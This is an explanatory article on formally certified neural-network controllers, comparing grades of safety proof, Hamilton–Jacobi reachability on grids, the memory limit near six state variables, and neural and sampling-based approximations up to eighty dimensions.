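# The largest formally certified learning-enabled controllers, by state dimension and network size

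## What counts as a certified controller, and how its size is measured

A learning-enabled controller is a control system in which a trained component, usually a neural network, chooses the actions. Researchers have trained such controllers to stabilise a quadrotor, keep a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, advise pilots on avoiding a collision and set doses of an antibiotic. Evidence that they are safe usually comes from testing, which does not show what happens in untested states. Over the past decade, a smaller number of researchers have tried to prove mathematically that no state in a given range leads to a failure. The resulting proofs cover systems smaller than most applications need, and how much smaller depends on what the proof establishes.

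### The closed loop and the safety property

In control engineering, the plant is the system being controlled, such as a car, an aircraft or a patient's bloodstream. Its state is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, and the state dimension is the length of that list. In *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019), a model racing car drives along a corridor, and its state has four entries: two position coordinates, speed and heading. A plant model describes how the state changes under each action. For physical systems, the model is usually a set of differential equations. For discrete systems, it is a transition relation, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines as a set of possible steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.

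The controller is a function from measurements to actions. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and reward, the controller is called the policy. The network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. A common one, the ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights and constants, which are the network's parameters.

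A controller and its plant form a closed loop because each action changes the state, and so changes the controller's next input. The loop is *x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, π(*x*ₜ)), where *f* is the plant's rule and π is the policy. Most physical plants move continuously but the network acts at intervals, so in the usual model the controller reads the state every tenth of a second or so and holds the action constant until the next reading. Engineers call this sample-and-hold or zero-order hold, the term used in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026).

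A safety property specifies which states the loop must avoid, and for how long. A typical example is a cruise-control problem from the yearly competition described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). The car ahead brakes suddenly, and for the next five seconds the gap must not fall below 10 plus 1.4 times the speed of the car behind. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives the general definition. Let *X*ₜ be the set of states that the loop can occupy at step *t*, starting anywhere in an initial set, and let *A*(*t*) be the unsafe states at that step. The loop is safe if *X*ₜ and *A*(*t*) share no states for any *t* from 0 to the final step *T*. Many problems also require every run to enter a goal region by a deadline.

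### Four grades of claim

A formal certificate is a proof that a property holds for every state in a stated set, given a stated model of the plant. Safe simulations, however many, are not such a proof. Falsification, the deliberate search for a failing case, is good at finding bugs, as Manganaris and colleagues note, but a search that finds none does not prove that the property holds. Published safety claims for neural controllers fall into four grades, three of them formal certificates and one statistical.

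An unlimited-time proof shows that the closed loop never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs. It usually uses an invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe ones. From any state in the set, the loop's next step stays in the set.

A finite-horizon proof covers a stated length of time or number of control steps, called the horizon, and makes no claim about what follows. Most such proofs use reachable sets, the sets of all states the loop can be in at each moment. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that computing these sets exactly is generally intractable for nonlinear plants with neural controllers. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, which is a simpler set (often a box) guaranteed to contain the reachable set. If none of these simpler sets touches the unsafe region, the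 loop is safe up to the horizon. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of states the loop cannot reach. These extra states also carry over into the next step's computation, which makes safety over long horizons hard to prove.

A single-decision proof covers only the network. It shows that no input in a chosen set produces a forbidden output. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, where the proof must show that the network never prefers "forward" for any sensor reading within the noise bounds. The proof needs no model of the robot's motion, so it takes far less computation than one that does. But it doesn't cover where the robot goes next, and a policy that is robust at every step can still end in a collision when small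 errors compound over a long run.

Occasionally a single-decision proof is worth much more than that. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, built a network that chooses a dose of the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours, and derived an unlimited-time guarantee from a property of one dose. In their simplified patient model a dose *D* raises the drug concentration by at most κ*D*, where κ depends on the patient's blood volume and on how fast the body absorbs and clears the drug. Suppose that at every concentration *c* up to the toxic limit *C* the network's dose *f*(*c*) satisfies

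*c* + κ*f*(*c*) ≤ *C*.

Then no dose can push the patient over the limit, and the patient is still at or below it when the next dose is due, so by induction on the number of doses, the patient never exceeds it. The argument requires doses to be far enough apart that each one peaks before the next. A network verifier checks the inequality, and a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a mathematical argument) checks the induction. The method works because a one-line calculation bounds the plant's behavior after a dose, which is not possible for a vehicle whose tilt, speed and position all affect one another.

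A statistical guarantee uses random samples to bound the probability of failure. It holds with a stated confidence for states drawn in a stated way, and leaves some states unchecked. Its main advantage is speed. Marzari and colleagues report a comparison of methods that map the inputs on which a policy picks an unsafe action. On an aircraft collision-avoidance policy, the exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling method called RF-ProVe took 0.3 seconds and covered 90.5 per cent of the unsafe region with an error of 0.06 per cent. Not all of that speedup came from sampling, because a method called PREMAP covered 90.8 per cent in 12.8 seconds with zero error. Much of the exact method's time therefore went on the last tenth of the region.

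The same survey sorts the field by temporal scope (step-wise or multi-step), paradigm (formal or probabilistic) and strength of guarantee. The four grades follow that scheme with two changes. They split formal multi-step proofs into those with a horizon and those without, because the sizes reached differ so much, and they group all probabilistic results together. Only one formal entry in the survey's table of tools, a method based on neural Lyapunov functions, is multi-step. The table grades tools, but one tool can support more than one kind of claim, so the grade has to apply to the individual claim. For example, the table lists version 2.0 of the verifier NNV as step-wise, whereas Sirman and colleagues cite NNV as a closed-loop verifier.

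### What the proofs assume

Any proof about a closed loop holds for the plant model, and for the real plant only as far as the model is right. Ivanov and colleagues trained networks to steer the racing car using LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distance along a fan of rays. For seven controllers that used 21 rays, they proved that the modelled car, starting anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide, stays more than 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. They then ran the real car in a corridor of the same dimensions. Five of the seven controllers avoided the walls in nine runs out of ten, but one did so in only two runs and another in none. The proofs were correct, but the model left out reflections, and the sensor registers a reflected ray as open space. With most of the reflective surfaces covered, those last two controllers each had nine safe runs. In the unmodified corridor, two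 controllers that the tool had failed to verify did better than those two, with eight safe runs each.

Smaller modelling choices can also change whether the same network meets its specification. In one competition problem, a network must swing an inverted pendulum to within one radian of upright by half a second and hold it there until one second has passed. Three tools in the 2026 competition proved this for a pendulum that moves continuously under sample-and-hold control. A fourth tool, immrax, cannot represent sample-and-hold and treats the network as acting at every instant. Sasaki and colleagues report that the controller then fails. It also fails when Akinwande and colleagues replace the continuous motion with steps of 0.05 seconds.

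The choice of property is a further assumption. The vancomycin proof rules out overdose in a model that treats the body as a single well-mixed compartment, although more accurate models with several compartments exist. The proof does not address underdosing, so a network that never gave any drug would satisfy the inequality.

### State dimension and network size

We measure size by the plant's state dimension and the controller's network size, which is the number of hidden neurons (those between the input and output layers).

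Neither state dimension nor network size is the same as the number of inputs to the network. The racing car has four state variables, but the verified controllers took 21 or 41 LiDAR readings, and the computation needed for verification grew exponentially with the number of rays. A network can also have fewer inputs than the system has state variables. The cruise-control problem has six state variables, and its network has five inputs, two of which are constants. The vancomycin network has five inputs (drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight), but its safety property depends on the concentration alone. The verifier varies that one input and fixes the other four, so citing the result as a five-dimensional proof would overstate it.

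The parameter count is a separate measure. A layer with *m* inputs and *n* neurons has *n*(*m* + 1) parameters, so widening two adjacent layers raises the parameter count much faster than the neuron count. For most methods, the neuron count is the better guide to how hard a network is to verify. The weighted sums are linear, so a verifier can carry linear bounds through them without loss. The bounds become loose at the nonlinear functions, and each neuron has one.

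Even so, the neuron count is a rough guide. A ReLU neuron makes verification harder only if its input can be negative for some states in the set and positive for others; otherwise it behaves as a linear function. On a unicycle model with a 500-neuron controller, Akinwande and colleagues found only seven neurons whose input could take either sign in their initial pass. In the racing-car study, verifying one network with 256 hidden neurons took an average of 3,760 seconds per piece of the starting strip, while a network half its size, trained by the same algorithm, took 8,641. The corridor's geometry explains part of that gap, because the smaller network's runs branched more often over which wall a ray would hit. But Ivanov and colleagues also conclude that a large, smooth network can be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one.

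A complete description also includes the time horizon and the initial set. A proof over 50 control steps has to account for the network 50 times, and a wider initial set means the over-approximation must cover more states from the start.

### A quadrotor against a docking spacecraft

Two problems from the 2026 competition show how much these measures can differ. In one, a network stabilises a quadrotor's altitude. In the other, a network steers a spacecraft towards another spacecraft under a speed limit that drops as the two get closer.

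| | Quadrotor | Spacecraft docking |
|---|---|---|
| State dimension | 12 | 4 |
| Hidden layers | 3 of 64 neurons | 2 of 256 neurons |
| Network outputs | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden neurons | 192 | 512 |
| Parameters | 9,347 | 67,586 |
| Horizon in control steps | 50 | 40 |
| Neuron evaluations over the horizon | 9,600 | 20,480 |
| State variables that start from a range | 6 | 4 |

The parameter counts follow from the layer widths. The quadrotor network has 64 × 13 + 64 × 65 + 64 × 65 + 3 × 65 = 9,347 parameters, and the spacecraft network has 256 × 5 + 256 × 257 + 2 × 257 = 67,586. The spacecraft count excludes some extra linear layers that pre-process the inputs and post-process the outputs. The number of neuron evaluations is the number of hidden neurons times the number of control steps, which is how many evaluations a proof must cover when it unrolls the loop over the whole horizon.

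Which controller is larger depends on the measure. The quadrotor has three times as many state dimensions as the spacecraft, but the spacecraft's controller has 2.7 times as many hidden neurons, about seven times as many parameters and about twice as many neuron evaluations. None of these figures predicts which problem is harder. In 2026, two tools verified the quadrotor on the full initial set and none did so for the spacecraft, even though the quadrotor's equations of motion are strongly nonlinear and the spacecraft's are linear. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the spacecraft's speed limit, which is a nonlinear condition on the state.

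The initial set can change the claim more than any of the sizes. The quadrotor's six position and velocity variables each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, while its angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero, so the starting uncertainty has six dimensions although the system has twelve states. The tool JuliaReach could not prove the property from that set, but could when the six variables started between −0.004 and 0.004, a set whose volume is smaller by a factor of 10¹². Both results are for twelve states and 192 neurons. For the spacecraft, JuliaReach needed only the ranges of the two starting velocities to be halved, which cuts the volume to a quarter.

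A claim to be the largest certified controller needs to include the state dimension, network size, horizon, initial set and grade of claim. Comparisons make sense only between results of the same grade. Within a grade, one result surpasses another outright only if its state dimension and network size are at least as large, its horizon is at least as long, and its initial set is no easier. A result with a larger state dimension but a smaller network, such as the quadrotor compared with the spacecraft, holds a record for state dimension only.

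## Grid-based reachability and the limit near six state variables

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds every state from which a plant can still avoid failure under the worst possible disturbance. The calculation uses only the plant's equations, so engineers can use the result to constrain a learned controller of any size. But the computation required grows exponentially with the state dimension and becomes impractical on ordinary computers beyond about six state variables.

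### The value function

The calculation starts with a function *l*(*x*) that gives the distance from the state *x* to the edge of the unsafe set, positive outside the set and negative inside. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small car on a race track as an example. The car's state has five entries: two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. Here *l*(*x*) is the smallest of the distance to the edge of the track and the amounts by which speed and turn rate stay within their limits, so it turns negative as soon as the car breaks any one limit.

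A positive *l*(*x*) does not make a state safe, because a fast car near the edge may be unable to turn in time. The value function *V*(*x*, *t*) takes the future into account. It is the smallest *l* that the run will reach between time *t* and the final time *T*, if the controller's actions *u* keep that number as large as possible and the disturbance *d* makes it as small as possible:

*V*(*x*, *t*) = max over *u* of min over *d* of min over τ from *t* to *T* of *l*(*x*(τ)).

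The disturbance is anything the controller does not command but that stays within known bounds, such as wind or the movements of another aircraft. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) models this as a two-player game in which the disturbance may depend on the controller's action at each instant, but not on its future actions. Real wind does not respond to steering, but the game allows this so that the result covers the worst disturbance within those bounds.

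The states where *V* is zero or negative form the backward reachable tube. From any state in the tube, some disturbance forces the plant into the unsafe set before time *T*, whatever the controller does. From any state outside it, the controller can keep the plant safe.

The value function satisfies the following equation, a form of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation:

min{ ∂*V*/∂*t* + *H*(*x*, ∇*V*), *l*(*x*) − *V*(*x*, *t*) } = 0, with *V*(*x*, *T*) = *l*(*x*),

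where *H*(*x*, ∇*V*) = max over *u* of min over *d* of ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*).

Here *f* is the plant's rate of change. The gradient ∇*V* gives the slope of *V* along each state variable, so ∇*V* · *f* is the rate at which the plant's motion changes *V*. The Hamiltonian *H* is that rate under the best control action and the worst disturbance. The term ∂*V*/∂*t* is the rate at which *V* changes at a fixed state as the remaining horizon shrinks. When *H* and ∂*V*/∂*t* sum to zero, *V* stays constant along a run with the best actions and the worst disturbance. When their sum is positive, the second expression must be zero, so *V* = *l*(*x*) and the plant is now at its closest approach to the unsafe set. At the final time no motion remains, so *V* equals *l* everywhere.

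### Solving the equation on a grid

For nonlinear plants the equation rarely has a closed-form solution, so software solves it on a grid of states. The solver first sets *V* to *l* at every grid point, which is the correct value at the final time, and then works backwards in small time steps. At each point it estimates ∇*V* from the neighbouring values, finds the best action and the worst disturbance, and computes the value one step earlier. If the new value exceeds *l*(*x*), the solver lowers it to *l*(*x*). The race car's best action is to accelerate fully if *V* rises with speed and brake fully if *V* falls with speed, and the same rule applies to turning.

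The Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy stability condition limits the time step in proportion to the grid spacing, so a finer grid also needs more time steps. Doubling the points per axis in five dimensions requires 32 times as many points and twice as many steps, or 64 times the computation.

For many plants, *V* stops changing once the horizon is long enough, because extra time rarely helps a controller that has already had time to react. The race-car solution stopped changing at a horizon of five seconds, so its safe set holds for unlimited time.

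Whether such a solution counts as a proof depends on the error the grid introduces. Wang and colleagues state that suitable numerical schemes converge to the true value function as the grid spacing and time step shrink to zero. On any actual grid, however, the result is an approximation, and convergence alone does not show whether the computed tube is too large or too small. A tube that is too small is dangerous because it omits states from which the plant will fail.

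Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, give a sense of how large the error can be. They compared their own solver with an established library on a four-dimensional pursuit problem. With default settings, their tube was between 7.1 and 7.5 per cent smaller than the library's on grids from 31 to 51 points per axis, and the gap barely shrank on the finer grids. Both programs use standard methods, and Weekly and Bayen traced the gap to differences in how each extends *V* past the edge of the grid and how much artificial smoothing it applies. When they matched both settings, the tubes agreed to within 0.6 per cent.

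A grid solution therefore approximates a formal certificate but is not strictly one. A designer can allow for the approximation error by treating states with a small positive *V* as unsafe, but choosing that margin rigorously requires a bound on the error.

### A filter around a controller of any size

A safety filter can also use the value function to supervise any other controller. At each moment it looks up *V* at the current state and lets the learned controller's action through while *V* is positive. When *V* falls to zero, the filter substitutes the action that achieves the maximum in *H*, which steers the plant away from the unsafe set as fast as possible. The solver never evaluates the network, so the guarantee does not depend on the network's size. Weekly and Bayen propose such filters for vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and instructions into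 robot movements.

Bansal and colleagues describe an early test on a quadrotor that was learning to fly by reinforcement learning. The safety analysis modeled the vehicle as a point mass and used flight data to refine its assumptions. The quadrotor trained without crashing and retreated from a strong disturbance that the experimenters introduced.

The guarantee applies to the filtered loop, and the network on its own may still be unsafe. The filter also doesn't ensure that the plant finishes its task. Wang and colleagues point out that if the network keeps driving the plant towards the boundary, the repeated switching can make the motion erratic. They also warn that the continuous-time theory assumes the filter can step in at any instant, so under sample-and-hold control a designer has to check what happens between readings. A filtered loop can hold a record for state dimension but not for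 network size.

### Verifying one fixed network

The same equation can check a particular network with no filter. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, fix the controller π, which leaves two free inputs: the disturbance *d* and the error *e* in the controller's estimate of the state. The maximum over actions then disappears from the Hamiltonian:

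*H* = min over *d* and *e* of ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, π(*x* + *e*), *d*).

The tube now contains every state from which this controller can fail, including states from which a better one would have stayed safe.

Finding that minimum exactly is hard when π is a network. Instead, Lin and colleagues use the verifier α,β-CROWN at each grid point to compute lower and upper bounds on the network's action over all allowed errors. They assume the worst action in that range. This can only lower *H*, so the computed tube contains the true one, apart from grid error. Network size matters again because the verifier must bound the network at every grid point, and loose bounds enlarge the tube.

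In one test, a rover with three state variables (two position coordinates and heading) drives at one metre per second near a round obstacle. Its position estimate may be off by up to half a metre along each axis, and its heading by up to 0.1 radians. The network has two hidden layers of 128 neurons each and 17,153 parameters. On a single GPU, with a grid of 100 points per axis, computing the network bounds took about 17 seconds and solving the equation took about 10.

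Lin and colleagues ran the set-based verifier NNV 2.0 on the same problem, which took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. Its tube had 1.9 times the volume of the grid's tube over a 0.5-second horizon and 3.2 times over 2.5 seconds. NNV enclosed its sets in a box at every step, so extra states accumulated over time, whereas a grid can represent a tube of any shape. The comparison covers one obstacle, and the two methods ran on different hardware, but it shows why a grid is attractive when the plant has few enough variables.

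In a second test, the rover's position error now grows for as long as its headlights are off, and a conventional optimising controller steers it. The researchers simulated 10,000 runs from each grid state with random errors. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the grid solution identified. The grid solution also provided the errors that cause the collisions.

In their aircraft-taxiing example, a network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading from camera images, and a short formula with two constants does the steering. The proof assumes that the network's errors stay within bounds taken from a set of test images, and does not analyse the network itself. If the bounds cover 99.68 per cent of the observed errors, the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds from its starting state, but if they are widened to cover 99.7 per cent, it can leave the runway. The guarantee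 therefore depends on a few rare errors in the test set.

### Where memory runs out

All three of these tests have three state variables. With 50 points per axis and four bytes per value, one copy of *V* needs the following amount of memory:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.25 million | 25 MB |
| 5 | 312.5 million | 1.25 GB |
| 6 | 15.6 billion | 62.5 GB |
| 7 | 781 billion | 3.1 TB |
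| 10 | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ | 390,000 TB |

Each extra variable multiplies the memory needed by 50, so ten times the memory adds about 0.6 of a dimension (log 10 / log 50), and a thousand times adds fewer than two. Four bytes per value seem to be enough, since switching from eight bytes to four in Weekly and Bayen's four-dimensional tests changed the tube by at most 0.1 per cent of its cells.

Solvers usually need more than one array the size of the grid. Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022) explain in *OptimizedDP* that ToolboxLS, a widely used MATLAB package, stores each intermediate quantity in such an array. In six dimensions, the derivatives of *V* along the six axes would alone take 375 GB at 50 points per axis. Their own library computes each point's new value in one pass without storing those arrays. It handles up to six dimensions, which in their experience is the limit for a personal computer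 with 32 GB of memory.

Grid resolution sets this limit. The old and new copies of *V* together fit into 32 GB with 39 points per axis in six dimensions and with 23 in seven. If one axis covers 20 metres, 23 points are about 90 centimetres apart, which is too coarse for a vehicle that has to pass close to obstacles.

A decade ago the limit was lower. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, presented a quadrotor with six state variables as a high-dimensional system that needed a special method. According to Bui and colleagues, ToolboxLS could not handle more than four dimensions. More recent sources put the limit at six. Feng, Qiu and Bansal train neural networks to approximate *V* in higher dimensions. Their 2025 paper, *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, describes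 grids beyond six dimensions as intractable. Wang and colleagues (2026) give the same limit for standard hardware.

The old limit of four dimensions was due more to available memory than to the software, which accepts any number. Wang and colleagues used ToolboxLS itself to solve the five-dimensional race-car problem. Their grid had 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, or about 159 million. They kept it to that size by using only 13 points for speed and 17 for turn rate.

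Faster processors raise the dimension limit only slightly. Weekly and Bayen wrote a solver for graphics processors that handles two to four dimensions. On an NVIDIA RTX 4000 Ada, a workstation card with 20 GB of memory, it solves a four-dimensional problem with 51 points per axis in 0.22 seconds, while the established library takes 3.9 seconds on the same card. At 50 points per axis, that 17.5-fold speedup offsets the added computation of only about 0.7 of a dimension. With 31 points per axis, the solver takes 16 milliseconds, fast enough to recompute the tube about 60 times a second as wind or obstacles change. Earlier filters relied on a tube computed once in advance, which stops being valid when conditions change.

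At the same speed per point, a grid with 51 points per axis would take about 11 seconds in five dimensions and 10 minutes in six. These times are optimistic, because the solver is fast partly because its grids are small enough to fit in the processor's cache. Even so, a single copy of the six-dimensional grid needs 70 GB, so the card would run out of memory long before the running time became unreasonable.

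### Splitting the plant

Larger plants become tractable when the solver can exploit their structure. Chen and colleagues split a plant into subsystems, which may share variables, so that each subsystem's motion depends only on its own variables and the control. For example, a car moving at constant speed *v* has position coordinates *p* and *q* and heading θ. Its *p* coordinate changes at the rate *v* cos θ and its *q* coordinate at the rate *v* sin θ. Neither coordinate affects the other, so the car splits into the pairs (*p*, θ) and (*q*, θ), and two two-dimensional grids replace one three-dimensional grid.

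Chen and colleagues applied the method to a ten-variable model of a quadrotor near hover, which splits into two subsystems of four variables and one of two. At 50 points per axis, the three grids together take about 50 MB, while a single ten-dimensional grid would take 390,000 TB.

The method also requires the unsafe set to be an intersection or a union of sets defined on the subsystems. If it is an intersection, the plant fails only when both subsystems end in their own unsafe sets. Failure is then unavoidable exactly when it is unavoidable in each subsystem, so intersecting the two results gives the correct answer. A union is harder to handle when the subsystems share a control. A car heading into a corner may be able to avoid the left wall by turning right or the right wall by turning left, but not both walls at once. Neither subsystem's calculation marks that state as unsafe, so a union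 of the two results would miss it.

This reasoning applies to failure at the end of the horizon. If earlier failures also count, the subsystems may enter their unsafe sets at different times, and Chen and colleagues derive separate conditions for that case. With disturbances, the combined result can be slightly conservative.

Many plants do not separate this neatly, but an analyst can still split one by treating some of its variables as disturbances. Bansal and colleagues report that this keeps the guarantee but loses some accuracy, because the analysis allows for combinations of values that the real plant never reaches. For groups of vehicles, they describe a ranking scheme in which each vehicle plans around all higher-ranked ones as moving obstacles, so no single calculation has to cover the whole group.

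### Solving for one state at a time

Hopf-type formulas avoid the grid. They express *V* at a single state and time as the solution of a minimisation problem, which a computer can solve without storing *V* anywhere else. Bansal and colleagues describe the formula for linear plants, including time-varying ones. Weekly and Bayen cite later extensions to nonlinear plants, which use a linear approximation, bound its error and treat that error as an extra disturbance. The guarantee then holds at high state dimension, but it becomes more conservative as the error bound grows, so strongly nonlinear plants benefit least.

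The user gets answers only for chosen states, not a map of the whole safe set. That can be enough for a filter, which needs *V* and its gradient only at the current state, if the computer solves each minimisation quickly enough.

### Results by date

Every grade below is subject to grid error. The 2025 entry verifies one network. The others compute safe sets that can serve as filters around a controller of any size.

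| Year | States | Method | Grade of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10 | Separate grids for subsystems of 4, 4 and 2 variables (Chen and colleagues) | Finite horizon |
| 2022 | Up to 6 | Single grid on a personal computer, as a stated capacity (Bui and colleagues) | Finite horizon |
| 2025 | 3 | Single grid with bounds on a fixed network of 256 hidden neurons (Lin and colleagues) | Finite horizon of 2.5 seconds |
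| 2026 | 4 | Single grid of 6.8 million points, solved in 0.22 seconds on one GPU (Weekly and Bayen) | Finite horizon |
| 2026 | 5 | Single grid of 159 million points (Wang and colleagues) | Unlimited time |

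## Neural approximations of the safe set, up to eighty dimensions

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates the value function *V* at a given state and time. It handled ten state variables, and a successor has handled 80. But training does not limit the error at any particular state, so most of the results below rely on simulation or statistical guarantees. The only formal proof among them covers a plant with two state variables.

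### Training on the equation

DeepReach trains its network on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation because nobody has correct values of *V* for a ten-variable plant to use in supervised training. Each training step draws about 65,000 random states and times, computes the network's value at each one and its slopes along time and every state variable, and inserts them into the equation. The exact *V* would make the left-hand side zero. Any difference from zero is the residual, and training adjusts the weights to shrink its average size. A second loss term penalizes differences between *V* and *l* at the final time, because otherwise a constant function could also satisfy the equation. Training begins at the final time, where the answer is known, and gradually extends to earlier times.

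The residual depends on the slopes of *V*, so the network has to approximate those accurately too. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slopes are piecewise constant. Bansal and Tomlin used sine activation functions instead, and the common alternatives they tried had mean squared errors about ten times as large.

The network has three layers of 512 neurons, or roughly half a million parameters, which fit in about 2 MB. Each additional state variable adds one input and 512 weights, whereas it would make a grid with 50 points per axis 50 times larger. Training took 16 hours for three state variables and 25 hours for ten, mostly because the first phase was longer. The time per step rose only from about 0.52 to 0.56 seconds.

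The network's capacity does have to grow if *V* becomes more complicated. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect DeepReach to overcome the exponential growth in computation in general. They suggest it worked in nine and ten dimensions because the value functions of many common robots have a simpler, low-dimensional structure.

### Coupled plants and copies

DeepReach's own examples are groups of small vehicles. In the simplest, one vehicle chases another, and three variables (relative position and heading) describe the chase. DeepReach's mean squared error against an almost exact solution was 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. Bansal and Tomlin then described the same chase by each vehicle's own position and heading. This doubled the variables to six without changing the underlying problem, and the error stayed about the same, at 2.1 × 10⁻⁴.

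The nine-variable problem has one pursuer and two evaders, and the ten-variable problem has two five-variable cars passing a stranded one. The vehicles' equations of motion are independent, so only the collision condition links them. The pursuer can sometimes force the evaders to collide from states that look safe when each pair of vehicles is analysed alone. Bansal and Tomlin had no exact solution for these problems and relied on simulated runs. The evaders collided when the pursuer started inside the extra unsafe region found by analysing all three vehicles together, and narrowly escaped when it started just outside.

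In this training, the residual can look small while the learned *V* is far from the truth. Feng and colleagues' 2025 method addresses this by adding approximate values from model predictive control, which chooses actions by simulating their consequences. From a sampled state, the program simulates many random control sequences, keeps the one that stays farthest from the unsafe set, then varies it and repeats. Some controller achieves the resulting value, so it cannot exceed the true *V* except through time-step error, though it may be lower. The network then trains on both these values and the residual. For long horizons, the program simulates only a short stretch and uses the learned *V* for the rest.

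This method's largest problem is a publisher–subscriber system with 40 state variables. One variable, the publisher, has no control input, and each of the 39 subscribers has its own control input. In effect, the system is many copies of a small plant that share one variable. Its dynamics decompose into smaller problems, so researchers can compute a reference solution. The largest single coupled plant in the same work is a quadrotor with 13 variables: three for position, four for orientation, three for velocity and three for rotation rate. The orientation variables form a quaternion of length one, so only 12 of the 13 variables are independent.

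*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) doubled the publisher–subscriber system to 80 variables. For plants whose motion depends linearly on the controls, the best setting of each control is at one of its two limits. The program chooses between them without using slopes, by simulating one short step with each limit and comparing the network's values at the two resulting states. It does the same for each disturbance, and a second network is trained to reproduce the choices. The method also divides the horizon into windows and trains separate networks for each, starting with the last window and working backwards.

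On the 80-variable system, the gradient-free method wrongly labelled 2.10 per cent of the failing states as successful, and the older 2025 method had an error of 2.12 per cent. The 2025 method did much worse on a 13-variable quadrotor that had to fly through a gate. No part of its learned safe set passed a statistical check, while the gradient-free method's verified set covered 3.65 per cent of the state space. The share is small because most random starting states fail whatever the controller does, as gravity soon pulls the vehicle past its speed limit. The 13-variable plant was therefore the harder one, and the dimension of a system made of copies is a poor guide to how large a coupled plant a method can handle.

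### Checking accuracy without an exact solution

The quadrotor has no reference solution, so researchers simulate the learned controller from random starts. A crash exposes an error if the starting state was labelled safe, but proves little if it was labelled unsafe, because a better controller might have survived. To test for that, Feng and colleagues compared their gate controller with two conventional planners. It succeeded from 4.8 per cent of random starts, against 0.3 and 2.1 per cent for the planners, but this comparison does not show how much better the best possible controller would do.

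Even where a reference exists, which method does better can depend on the measure. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares learned boundaries with the reference on 100 two-dimensional slices of the 40-variable publisher–subscriber system. The 2025 method drew the wrong number of boundary curves on 72 slices and no boundary on nine. Contract2Reach got the number wrong on 27 and always drew a boundary. By volume, however, the 2025 method did better, with 0.25 per cent of the states it labelled safe failing in simulation, against 3.04 per cent for Contract2Reach. Errors on a slice barely affect volume measures because a slice occupies a negligible share of a 40-dimensional space, but they matter for a safety filter, which acts exactly at the boundary.

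The two methods performed similarly on the 13-variable quadrotor, which Lee and colleagues could check only by simulation. Of the states that Contract2Reach labelled safe, 0.24 per cent failed, compared with 0.14 per cent for the 2025 method.

The gradient-free method's largest input count comes from a racing car. The value network takes 16,389 inputs: an overhead image of 128 × 128 pixels, four measurements of the car's motion and a disturbance setting. The car has far fewer state variables than this (the 2025 method used a seven-variable model for the same class of car). Nobody has equations for how the pixels change, and Feng and colleagues treated the whole system as a black box and tested it by driving. Over 50 simulated trials of 40 seconds each, the filtered car never crashed, while the unfiltered controller crashed in 56 per cent of trials on the training tracks and 48 per cent on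 new ones. A small physical car then completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision.

### What random samples can support

A small average residual does not bound the error at a state that training never sampled. In ten dimensions, a region that spans a tenth of each variable's range fills one ten-billionth of the state space. The main phase of DeepReach's training draws 6.5 billion states (100,000 batches of 65,000), so on average fewer than one state would land in that region, and training could miss an error confined to it.

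The usual remedy is to test the learned safe set after training. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) notes that the learned *V* can deviate substantially from the true one, and seeks the largest safe set that a probabilistic guarantee can support. A designer keeps only the states where *V* exceeds a threshold, draws fresh random states from that set and simulates the learned controller from each. A higher threshold gives a smaller set with fewer failures.

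The number of samples follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the controller fails from at least 0.1 per cent of the set. A random start then succeeds with probability at most 0.999, and *N* independent starts all succeed with probability at most 0.999ᴺ. That probability drops to one in a million when

*N* = ln(10⁻⁶) / ln(0.999) ≈ 13,809.

About 13,800 runs without a failure support a failure probability below 0.1 per cent, with 99.9999 per cent confidence. The calculation does not involve the state dimension, so the same number of runs is enough for two variables or 80. Lowering the limit to one in a billion, at the same confidence, would take about 13.8 billion runs without a failure. By the same reasoning, the racing car's 50 crash-free trials support only a crash rate below about 5.8 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

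This is a statistical guarantee because up to 0.1 per cent of the set may still lead to failure, and those states cannot be located from the samples. When the gradient-free method was tested on the two-car problem, 286 of 100,000 simulated runs from ordinary traffic positions failed. A single failure would refute a formal certificate, but Feng and colleagues report 100 per cent of that region as verified because their criterion allows a violation rate of up to 1 per cent.

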